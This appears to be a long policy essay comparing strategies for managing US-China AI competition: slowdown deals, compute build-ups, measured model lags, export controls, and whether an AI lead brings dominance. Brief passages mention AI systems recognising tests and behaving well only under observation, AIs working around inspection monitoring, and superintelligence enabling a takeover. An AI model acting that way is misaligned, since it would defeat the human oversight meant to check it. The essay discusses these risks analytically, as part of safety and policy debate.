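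A collapse late in the deal could be far worse than an early one. Davidson (2026) compares the build-up to a city that keeps a fire outside its gates while filling its streets with dry wood, and calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder* uses an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A process that once took a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). A commenter reasonably objects that some experiments take a week however many chips there are. Even if the true speed-up were a tenth of Davidson's figure for 2040, the year would shrink to about six days.

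The threat of destruction is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that it would. A cheater might finish before anyone noticed, or copy its best model to a safe place before the missiles arrived. Inspectors would face millions of expert-level AIs looking for ways around the monitoring. And once Europe or another third party had caught up, each country would depend on its rivals to destroy data centres it could not reach itself.

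Davidson worries most that leaders would not go through with retaliation. It would have to destroy the chip factories and robots of any country that could quickly rebuild its chips, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. Retaliation might also leave the victim further behind. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but the United States would hold 80% of the surviving reserves and China only 8%. If America cheated, a Chinese leader who retaliated would destroy China's near-parity. If China cheated, an American president who retaliated would regain America's old advantage. The American threat is therefore much easier to believe, which makes the deal safe only when China is the one tempted to cheat.

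Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but it would give AIs control of weapons before researchers had solved alignment, and a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

A simpler change would be to ban new chips and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. There would be less to destroy and no sudden jump in speed. But software leaks more easily, and small, efficient models may reason in ways people can't read. Davidson leans towards starting this way but is unsure. One contributor to the scenario prefers a similar variant and guesses that restricting compute alone would often gain 15 to 30 years.

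Davidson had raised this problem on a draft before publication. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's first-named author, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if faster scaling brings large benefits, verification is reliable and the destruction mechanism works. This concession is substantial because it makes the build-up the most conditional part of the plan. The plan could keep the slowdown and the openness without the build-up.

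### What the delay would cost

Economic critics object that slowing AI also delays cures and growth. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok sees Plan A as another request to pause while somebody works out what to do, and thinks companies already have good commercial reasons to make AI controllable. Larsen replied that the plan scales quickly to expert-level AI and only then stops. Alexander likewise tells people who want faster growth that economies in the scenario's "slow" world double within a year. By 2035, that world also has cancer cures and a citizen's dividend worth $1.6 million a year.

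These projections may well be too optimistic. Mowshowitz thinks they are, but he doesn't think the plan depends on them. The number of lives lost to the delay is easier to estimate roughly. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would otherwise prevent all of these deaths from 2030, and Plan A's AIs would do so only from 2035, the delay would lead to 300 million deaths, a little under 4% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about four percentage points. The authors believe it would cut the risk by much more than that, but someone who thinks the total risk is only 1% should reject the plan.

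Mowshowitz says that people who don't expect superintelligence at all should reject Plan A too. In their view, it would impose controls on computing for nothing. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure which camp is right, proposes that both agree now on warning signs that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines.

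The writer Ramez Naam calls the controls profoundly authoritarian in effect, though not in intent, and contrary to the spirit of American protections for speech and privacy. He has a point about privacy, because only AIs behind the frontier could run without keeping any record of what their users do. Mowshowitz answers that democracies accept more intrusive rules for taxes, drugs and epidemics, and that unregulated superintelligence could concentrate power far more than any chip registry would. As with growth, how persuasive this is depends on how seriously one takes superintelligence.

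### Whether a full halt would be safer

Other critics, who are more worried than its proponents, think Plan A goes too far. Nate Soares of MIRI calls it the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, then press ahead when they should back off. He hopes that an attempt at Plan A would produce enough evidence of danger to persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, sees not building superintelligence as the only good alternative to eventually handing control to AIs.

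Plan A's proponents make their largest concession about Plan S, which they say might even be better than their own plan. They say people should prefer it if they think a deal would be stable and that more capable AIs would add little to safety research. In their view, the best version of Plan S assumes that the halt will end and uses the years before then to prepare. It would differ from Plan A mainly in how soon AI starts to advance again.

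Suppose, for illustration, that a deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It has about a 57% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, but about a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. At 1% a year, the chances are about 90% and 74%. The fragility of a deal is therefore a reason to prefer Plan A to a halt, provided that Plan A's expert-level AIs really can help to solve alignment in about a decade. If alignment takes 30 years even with their help, Plan A's deal has to last as long as a halt would, and far more compute could be misused if it fails.

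## How much time safety needs and how much a lead provides

If making advanced AI safe takes one extra year, the United States might have a long enough lead over China to take that year without falling behind. If it takes ten years, no lead anyone has measured is long enough, and China has to slow down too. Much of the disagreement between the strategies is therefore about how much time safety needs and how long the US lead is, and nobody knows either well.

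### How long alignment might take

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a delay can greatly reduce a risk and still leave a large one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 15–25%. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each extra year of research cuts it by either half or a fifth (both rates are invented).

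| | Risk halves each year | Risk falls by a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|
| After 9 months | 12% | 17% |
| After 2 years | 5% | 13% |
| Time needed to reach 1% | 4.3 years | 13.4 years |

At the faster rate, Amodei and Lifland are both right, because two years help enormously but making the risk very small takes longer. At the slower rate, almost two-thirds of the risk remains after two years. So the dispute is partly about how fast alignment research reduces risk and partly about how much risk is tolerable. Lifland doesn't want anyone to build an AI that could end humanity until researchers know "with high confidence" how to do it safely.

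The recent evidence doesn't settle the rate. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. Failures like the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incident during a British government test give researchers specific behaviour to explain and try to remove. But Lifland can cite the same incidents as signs that leading companies still can't reliably align models far weaker than a superintelligence.

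The incidents are stronger evidence that alignment is unsolved than of how long it will take to solve. But I think they favour Lifland on one point. When a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour proves much less than a visible failure does, so even if someone found a method that worked, it could take a long time to become confident in it.

In his November essay, Amodei says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they understand its inner workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Amodei is surely right that care matters, but that leaves open how much risk a year of careful work would remove.

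The time needed also depends on how much safety work gets done each month. The same commenter reports that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could help as much as a longer delay. Companies also hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Even accounting for this, Lifland doesn't think a year or two would be enough, partly because the companies' plans are "nebulous". The companies would also be relying on AIs whose own alignment is in doubt.

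### How far behind Chinese models are

A lead in months usually means the age of the American model that a new Chinese model matches. To find that American model, testers have to combine results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a method from school exams, treating models as pupils and tasks as questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it has a one-half chance when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

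CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a similar method on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. In July, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports the scores from the most recent ranking, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

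| Source | Chinese models | Position relative to the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models since 2023 | 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months behind |
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI reads them | The same model | About 2 months behind |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Matches a model 6 months older overall, and one 4 months older on hacking |
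| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | "Significantly below" on hacking, with no figure in months |
| Artificial Analysis, via Qi | Kimi K3.1 Pro, late 2026 | 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 |

Amodei's own figure, that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead, fits most of these estimates. So does Ahmed's (2026) estimate, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag may be up to nine months.

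### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of tests matters most. DeepSeek's model got 96% on a set of university-run mathematics contest problems, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers can't train on private questions, and they can't leave out a test they did badly on. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. Its method is easier to trust than a company's selection of its own best scores, although CAISI is an agency of one of the two competing governments.

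Easy tests also explain why some reports find almost no gap. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7% in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Such percentages are a poor measure of a lead in time, because a test can't show how much better one model is when both score near 100%. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

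A model can also be level with its rivals at one skill and far behind at another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that OpenAI had launched its model only seven days before Kimi K3. Judging by the website test alone, the lead had vanished. But on a hacking test with 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. The hacking result matters more to a government worried about cyberattacks.

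Artificial Analysis changed its index in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering, scientific research and more private questions. According to Qi, a Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world fell sharply under the new index, and the best Chinese model is now twelfth. Qi thinks the new tests may measure a gap that the old ones did not, so the drop is weak evidence that China fell further behind in those weeks.

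The measured gap also depends on when it is measured, because companies release models in steps. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 when it came out in September 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so Qwen3-Max was about five months behind. If no better Chinese model had appeared by the end of December, the gap would have grown to more than eight months, even with no decline in Chinese developers' abilities. Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max is also 13 points wide, which is nearly a year of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch found for the frontier after September 2024. The ranges for most models are narrower.

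Faster progress also shortens the time it takes to make up a given difference in ability. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the best closed ones, a lag it estimated at four months. If progress had been 14 points a year, the same difference would have been a lag of about seven months. By the middle of the year the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so a shorter lag may partly reflect faster progress rather than a smaller difference in ability. Scaling01 estimates that the length of software task a model can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model with a nine-month lead can handle tasks nearly five times as long.

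All these measurements compare models that the public can use. If American companies hold back their best models for safety reasons, the American lead is longer than it looks, unless Chinese companies are doing the same.

### Where China's progress comes from

For a country considering a slowdown, the current gap matters less than how it would change afterwards. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capability into a homegrown part, built on its own chips, talent and data, and a part that it gets from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets, training environments bought from suppliers, help from American models, and distillation of their outputs.

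They think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly has a large effect and American companies can do something about it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense because the public versions of American models have safeguards against harmful requests, and a company can't copy answers it never receives. Qi says American companies are trying to stop abilities from spreading this way, which would force Chinese developers to rely more on their own methods, data and chips.

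But Qi also credits Chinese companies with real advances in algorithms, model design and efficiency, made with much less compute than American companies had. American companies cannot undo these advances by guarding their models' outputs. Published research is also available to everyone, so a leading country's methods contribute less to its lead as it publishes more of them.

Theft could end a lead much more suddenly. If spies copied the weights of the newest American model, China would have that model at once, however far behind its own models were. It would still need chips to run many copies, and the Americans would still have the staff and equipment to build the next model. Making distillation harder could make theft more tempting, so a country that blocks distillation should also guard against theft.

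### Whether export controls lengthen the lead

The American lead in compute, about nine to one, is the strongest reason to expect export controls to work. Parrack argues that as AI does more of the research, extra compute will increasingly mean more researchers as well as more experiments. In January, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity.

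Leaked chips matter because China starts with so few. If the American stock is nine times China's, leaks equal to a ninth of the American stock would double China's. Under the research formula that Tadepalli used, with the same number of human researchers, doubling China's compute would make its research about 37% faster, and halving its compute would make its research 27% slower. Both effects would be larger if AIs do most of the research.

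Chinese companies could buy those extra chips through permitted sales, smuggle them in, or rent computing time on them in another country. Amodei was still backing bills to tighten the rules in late November, so even strong supporters of the controls think they are too loose.

It is much harder to show how many months the controls have added. Washington began restricting advanced chips in October 2022, but Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, so it has no gap from before the controls to compare with later ones. Since 2023 the gap has varied between 4 and 14 months, which suggests other factors affect it a great deal. Ahmed connects the recent lag to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and Qi adds AI-driven research in the United States. When several causes act at once, a wider gap isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

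China is several years behind in making chips but has stayed only months behind in models. A critic of the export controls could conclude that chips matter less than supporters of the controls claim. A supporter could answer that Chinese companies have kept up by borrowing from American models and using foreign chips, and that tighter rules would reveal how much they depended on both. The controls probably slow China down, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute. Anthropic forecasts that tighter controls might lock in a lead of 12–24 months, but it competes with Chinese developers, and no gap measured in 2026 comes close to 24 months.

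### Subtracting one from the other

Suppose safety work needs 24 extra months and the American lead is nine months. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, China catches up once the American delay reaches nine months. The other 15 months have to come from slowing China or from an agreement to slow down together. With Amodei's range of 6–12 months for the lead, the shortfall is 12–18 months.

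Spending all nine months on safety uses up the whole lead. A government that wants to finish three months ahead can spend only six. If it spends nine because it believes that is its lead, but its true lead is four, it will end up five months behind. Measurements of the lead differ by more than five months, so a cautious government would plan on the low end.

Chip controls could make up some of the shortfall, but how much depends on how far away the danger is. Let D be the number of months the United States would need to reach dangerous AI at its normal speed, L its lead in months, and r China's speed as a fraction of that normal speed. China gets there after (D + L)/r months, and the United States can take equally long without falling behind. The extra time is therefore

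(D + L)/r − D.

With a lead of nine months, this gives:

| China's speed | Danger 12 months away | 24 months away | 36 months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of America's normal speed | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 80% | 14 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 60% | 23 months | 31 months | 39 months |

Controls that hold China to 80% of its normal speed never provide 24 months in this table. The earlier illustration of pacing, in which the same controls gave the Americans 22.5 months, tacitly assumed that the danger was 45 months of normal progress away. If it is 12 months away, China's speed has to fall to 58% to provide 24 months. By the research formula, if China had the same human researchers, its compute would have to fall to about 30% of what it would otherwise be. Export controls could hardly achieve that within a year or so, because they limit the chips China adds, not the chips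 it already owns.

China's dependence on American work helps more. If a share d of China's progress comes from the United States and slows in step with American progress, a lead of L months gives L/(1 − d) months of extra time, however far away the danger is. A nine-month lead gives 18 months if the share is one half, and 24 if it is five-eighths. Nobody has measured d, and it would be risky to plan on a high value, since Chinese companies would have a strong incentive to replace what they used to borrow. If the share is one half and the United States could cut it off completely rather than just slow it, the same lead would give 30 months when the danger is 12 months away.

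An agreement fills the gap more directly. If both countries stopped for 15 months and the United States then used up its nine-month lead, it would have its 24 months. The order matters because the United States would still have its lead if the joint halt came first and failed early, whereas using the lead first would leave it with nothing in reserve when negotiations began. Lifland would accept some of that disadvantage because, if the work takes ten years, even a 12-month lead provides only a tenth of the time.

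### If AI research makes the lead grow

The subtraction so far treats the lead as fixed, but AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen it. Suppose the danger is 24 months away at the old speed and the United States has just doubled its speed, so that it could get there in 12 months. China is nine months behind at the old speed. What the Americans gain depends on whether China speeds up when it reaches the level that the United States has reached now:

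| What China does after nine months | China reaches the danger after | Extra time for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its speed too | 21 months | 9 months |
| Speeds up by half | 25 months | 13 months |
| Doesn't speed up | 33 months | 21 months |

If China gets the same boost nine months later, the extra time is still nine months. It grows only if something, most likely a chip shortage, stops China from repeating the boost. Even if China gets no boost at all, the Americans are still three months short of 24 months.

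There is some evidence that the lead has started to grow. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and Qi thinks AI-driven research may be a more important cause of the new gap than the causes people usually discuss. Qi also asks whether the gap might just reflect the timing of releases, which a few months of rankings on a new index can't rule out. Chinese researchers can use American models in their own work, so part of the acceleration may spread to them unless American companies prevent it.

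A leader that lets its advantage grow before slowing down also gets closer to the dangerous level of AI. In this example, 12 months of racing at double speed would bring the United States to that level, and it would have to stop just short of it to get any benefit. It would have to judge that point correctly while AI did much of the research and people had less time to check each new model. Amodei's proposed waiting periods would make this safer, but they would also reduce the speed that was supposed to make the lead grow.

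## Whether an AI lead brings lasting dominance, and in whose hands

A growing lead matters most if the leader can eventually use it to control other countries. The entente strategy and MAIM both assume it can. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the usual term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead that the leader can keep or even extend indefinitely and turn into lasting power over the rest of the world.

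### From a lead to dominance

The route to dominance has five links:

1. AI takes over AI research, so a lead of months becomes a large difference in ability.
2. The leader turns that ability into new science, weapons and economic output.
3. The weapons overcome its rivals' defences, including their nuclear deterrents.
4. This happens before rivals can catch up, copy the technology or attack.
5. The leader keeps its advantage and can make other countries do what it wants.

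If each link has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a 17% chance. At 80% per link, it has about 33%.

People who believe in the chain think the first link makes the others easy. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of only months could be decisive, because AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking at least ten times as fast as a human. If one country's army owned them all, he thinks a war against it would be like a war between humans and mice.

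An OpenAI paper on international security gives an example of how faster research could threaten a nuclear deterrent. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing improve ten times as fast, the next ten years would bring a century of progress. The US Navy would still be putting its new missile submarines into service when sensing was already fifty years past the level expected at their retirement.

The third link in the chain may not be necessary. Amodei suggests that a country could take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate. He accepts that defences against AI weapons will improve, but thinks they will work only for countries with comparably powerful AI.

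### Where the chain could break

The first link is already partly in place, since AI does much of the work of improving AI. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that people still had to guide the research, but weaker evidence against a large speed-up, because AI can save researchers a lot of time without choosing the questions.

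Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly. Their main doubt is about the second link, because they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. Two of them made a similar argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which treats AI like electricity or the internet. Countries can remove some of these obstacles, and an army at war might do so faster than a hospital would.

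A country can also lead in one kind of AI and trail in another. In an example from Bauschard, the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Besides AI, drones need minerals, components, energy, trained engineers and a way to reach the battlefield. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) recommends that the US military use AI to exploit mass and deception, among other things. Mass favours whoever can build the most weapons, and deception can defeat an enemy with better sensors.

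In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) makes the fullest military case that an AI lead would not bring dominance. Weisiger argues that intelligence helps less in war than people assume, because enemies avoid being predictable. Germany's plan to conquer France in 1940 was brilliant, but it would have failed if the French and British had understood it sooner. A better planner could have chosen the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Intelligence alone also cannot get a cyberattack into a computer that isn't connected to a network.

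The advantage of speed also has limits. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets. An army that relies on AI would lose equipment constantly, so how fast factories replaced it would limit what the army could do. And winning battles may not bring political control. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

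Weisiger thinks nuclear weapons will continue to protect the countries that have them, because the weapons are easier to hide than to find. Better undersea sensing could change that, but an attacker would need near-perfect results. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each of a rival's ten missile submarines would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time. At 99%, it would still fail about one time in ten. Few governments would take that risk unless they could also stop the surviving missiles.

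These arguments are persuasive if the lead is a few months and the AI is only somewhat better than people. They are less persuasive if the AI is a superintelligence that could design and run its own factories, since past wars are a poor guide to such an opponent. *Against racing to AGI* argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's AI, but not one whose AI is slightly behind. The leader would therefore need a large lead when AI became powerful enough to matter.

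### What evidence would settle it

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models when an early AI lead fades and when it grows. Technology spreads to followers, which narrows the gap. But using AI produces data that improves it, and the profits pay for more infrastructure. These feedbacks widen the gap even without recursive self-improvement. In the simulations, the lead fades when the feedbacks are weak and grows into extreme dominance when they pass a critical threshold.

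An example with invented numbers shows why a threshold exists. A leader starts 10% ahead of its rival. Each year its advantages widen the gap by some percentage, and copying then removes 30% of the widened gap. If the yearly increase is 20%, the gap falls below 2% in ten years. If it is 100%, the gap reaches about 290% in the same period, which makes the leader almost four times as strong as its rival. At an increase of about 43%, the gap stays the same size from year to year.

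The most useful evidence would be whether gaps widen or close over several years. Epoch AI's measure of the gap between Chinese and American models has gone up and down since 2023, which doesn't yet look like runaway growth. Governments could also watch whether AI agents start to produce open-ended research that experts accept, whether the country with the best models gets new weapons into use faster, and how long an AI advantage lasts in a real war before the enemy counters it.

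The clearest evidence of whether an AI lead will last would come late, but RAND finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop a leader that has pulled away. Participants in a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether another country's AGI gave it a lasting advantage, but nobody has a reliable way to do that yet.

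### Who would hold the power at home

If dominance is possible, it matters a great deal who within the leading country controls the AI. The AI Futures Project warns that if one company had the only superintelligences, a tiny group or even a single person could hold the power. The AIs would offer them options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand this and carry on because each thinks he is the lesser evil.

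The claim that a company could gain lasting dominance depends on most of the same steps as the claim about national dominance, but a company would also have to overcome its own government. Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the actors he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He notes that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

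He worries that democracies' safeguards depend on people. Soldiers and officials can refuse to turn on their fellow citizens, but one person might command an army of drones without anyone's cooperation. He therefore wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but with great caution and perhaps oversight from outside the executive branch.

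Amodei published these limits in January 2026, and his company was soon in a dispute with the Pentagon over two of the four uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic's military contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use". On surveillance, Amodei objected that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current AI is too unreliable.

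The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated its AI as essential. He refused to remove the safeguards, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label under two laws.

In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest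 and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments should decide how their armies fight. Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the government, and a company that could veto them would also hold concentrated power. These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, not whether it may use AI for mass surveillance. A company's contract is a weak limit on the government's use of AI because the government can punish the company or buy from another. A stronger limit would have to come from Congress, and Amodei has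 called for civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment. The threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a president would not leave superintelligence in a company's hands for long.

Supporters of the entente can take some comfort from the same events. A company publicly refused the military and won part of its case in court, which would be very hard to imagine in China. Supporters argue that it is still much better for an imperfect democracy to win than an authoritarian state, because voters and judges can correct some of a democracy's abuses. Amodei compares AI in a democracy's hands to an immune system, which the body needs even though it can attack the body.

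That is a good reason to prefer an American winner, but a weaker reason to race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American victory has a 15% chance of ending in lasting tyranny and a Chinese victory an 80% chance, and that the United States has a 70% chance of winning. The race then has about a 35% chance of ending in tyranny, and almost a third of that comes from American victories. The AI Futures Project agrees that people should choose the lesser evil when they must, but prefers Plan A, under which nobody would have a monopoly on superintelligence. Amodei replies that a balance of power could still leave the world divided into autocratic spheres, each able to repress its own people indefinitely.

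### What other countries can expect

Most countries will not build frontier AI themselves. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI, and call its costs enormous. CFG, a European think tank, warns that power may concentrate among those who control models, chips and data centres, which would threaten the sovereignty of everyone else and of the EU in particular. The strategies offer these countries quite different things:

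| Strategy | What other countries get | What they have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Entente | A share of AI's benefits if they support the coalition | Its terms, including limits on trade with its rivals |
| Pacing | A lower risk of disaster | Little say in how fast the leaders go |
| MAIM | More time before superintelligence | Controls on chips, and the danger of a war between superpowers |
| Cooperation on safety | Shared research and better tests | A race that continues |
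| Conditional pause (MIRI's treaty) | Protection from superintelligence | The same limits, with sanctions or even sabotage if they refuse |
| Plan A | Companies of their own near the frontier, and public research | A pace that Washington and Beijing set |

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have the most leverage because of their chip industries. They could use it to demand a share of the profits and also limits on what the coalition's members do at home. Their laws may differ from America's in useful ways. For example, Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not have happened the same way in Europe.

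A country that hosts foreign data centres could threaten to seize them. Amodei points out that seizing them would let the country run powerful AI but not develop better models. Countries can also attack data centres, and Clancy and Naugle give the example of Iran targeting them with drones. This complicates MAIM, which depends on restraint by every country able to carry out such attacks, not just the superpowers. All this leverage will shrink if the leading AI countries learn to make their own chips and defend their data centres, so other countries have good reason to bargain early.

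### If dominance is unlikely

In the invented two-state game, winning alone was worth 100 and losing was worth 10. Suppose instead that a lead usually brings a modest advantage, worth 75 to the winner and 60 to the loser, but has some chance of bringing the original, decisive advantage. Sharing is still worth 70, and the risks of catastrophe stay the same. The table shows how a self-interested state behaves at different chances of dominance.

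| What the state does | Racing less dangerous | Racing more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Goes Slow whatever its rival does | Chance of dominance below 2.4% | Below 9.5% |
| Goes Slow if it trusts its rival to do the same | 2.4% to 32.5% | Above 9.5% |
| Goes Fast whatever its rival does | Above 32.5% | Never |

If dominance is almost impossible, a state should slow down even when its rival races, and nobody needs a treaty. But a fairly small chance of dominance is enough to make a state race when it expects its rival to. The 17% from the five-link chain falls in the middle row of both columns, where trust and inspections help most.

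However, the obstacles that keep a leader from dominating might also keep a misaligned AI from doing so. If these obstacles halve every risk of catastrophe in the game, racing becomes safe enough that a state should race when its rival does, even if dominance is impossible.

A low chance of dominance weakens the entente strategy, since holdouts can refuse the coalition's bargain without fearing conquest. It makes pacing easier, because the United States could slow down by more than its lead and still recover. MAIM loses much of its purpose because the slow state has less reason to sabotage its rival. In the earlier example, the slow state was left with 40 after successful sabotage, but in the less dangerous case it expects 48 if it does nothing. A conditional pause or Plan A would be easier to keep, since cheaters would gain less, though people who think AI is less powerful may also see less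 need for either.

The case for resilience is stronger if an AI lead does not bring lasting dominance. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. Part of their strategy is to develop ways to counter rivals' AI weapons. RAND researchers argue that lasting advantage depends more on how a country uses its models than on how it develops them. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends a strategy that works whether or not breakthroughs are easy to copy, because a country that guesses wrong could waste its resources and lose its lead.

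However, a false belief that an AI lead brings lasting dominance can lead governments to war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Weisiger thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. American officials who say that whoever wins the race will rule the world may therefore be making a Chinese attack more likely, even if they are wrong.

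## Whether China is racing and would keep an agreement

Americans who warn of Chinese dominance usually assume that China's leaders want to build superintelligence first, care little about losing control of it, and would cheat on any agreed limit. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. The Soviet Union, for example, raced to build nuclear missiles, feared nuclear war, and mostly kept the treaties that limited them. But it also signed a ban on biological weapons while secretly running a huge programme to make them.

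### What China's government wants from AI

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, describes the few years that followed as a time of ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026), the government still wants to lead in cutting-edge AI but now expects companies to follow increasingly complex rules.

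But a country can lead in AI without building superintelligence. The Chinese government's main current programme, AI Plus, began in August 2025 and promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. Its targets are for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it sets no date for AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, who teaches at Renmin University and often talks with officials, urges China to win markets in third countries by selling as cheaply as possible, "even at a loss if necessary".

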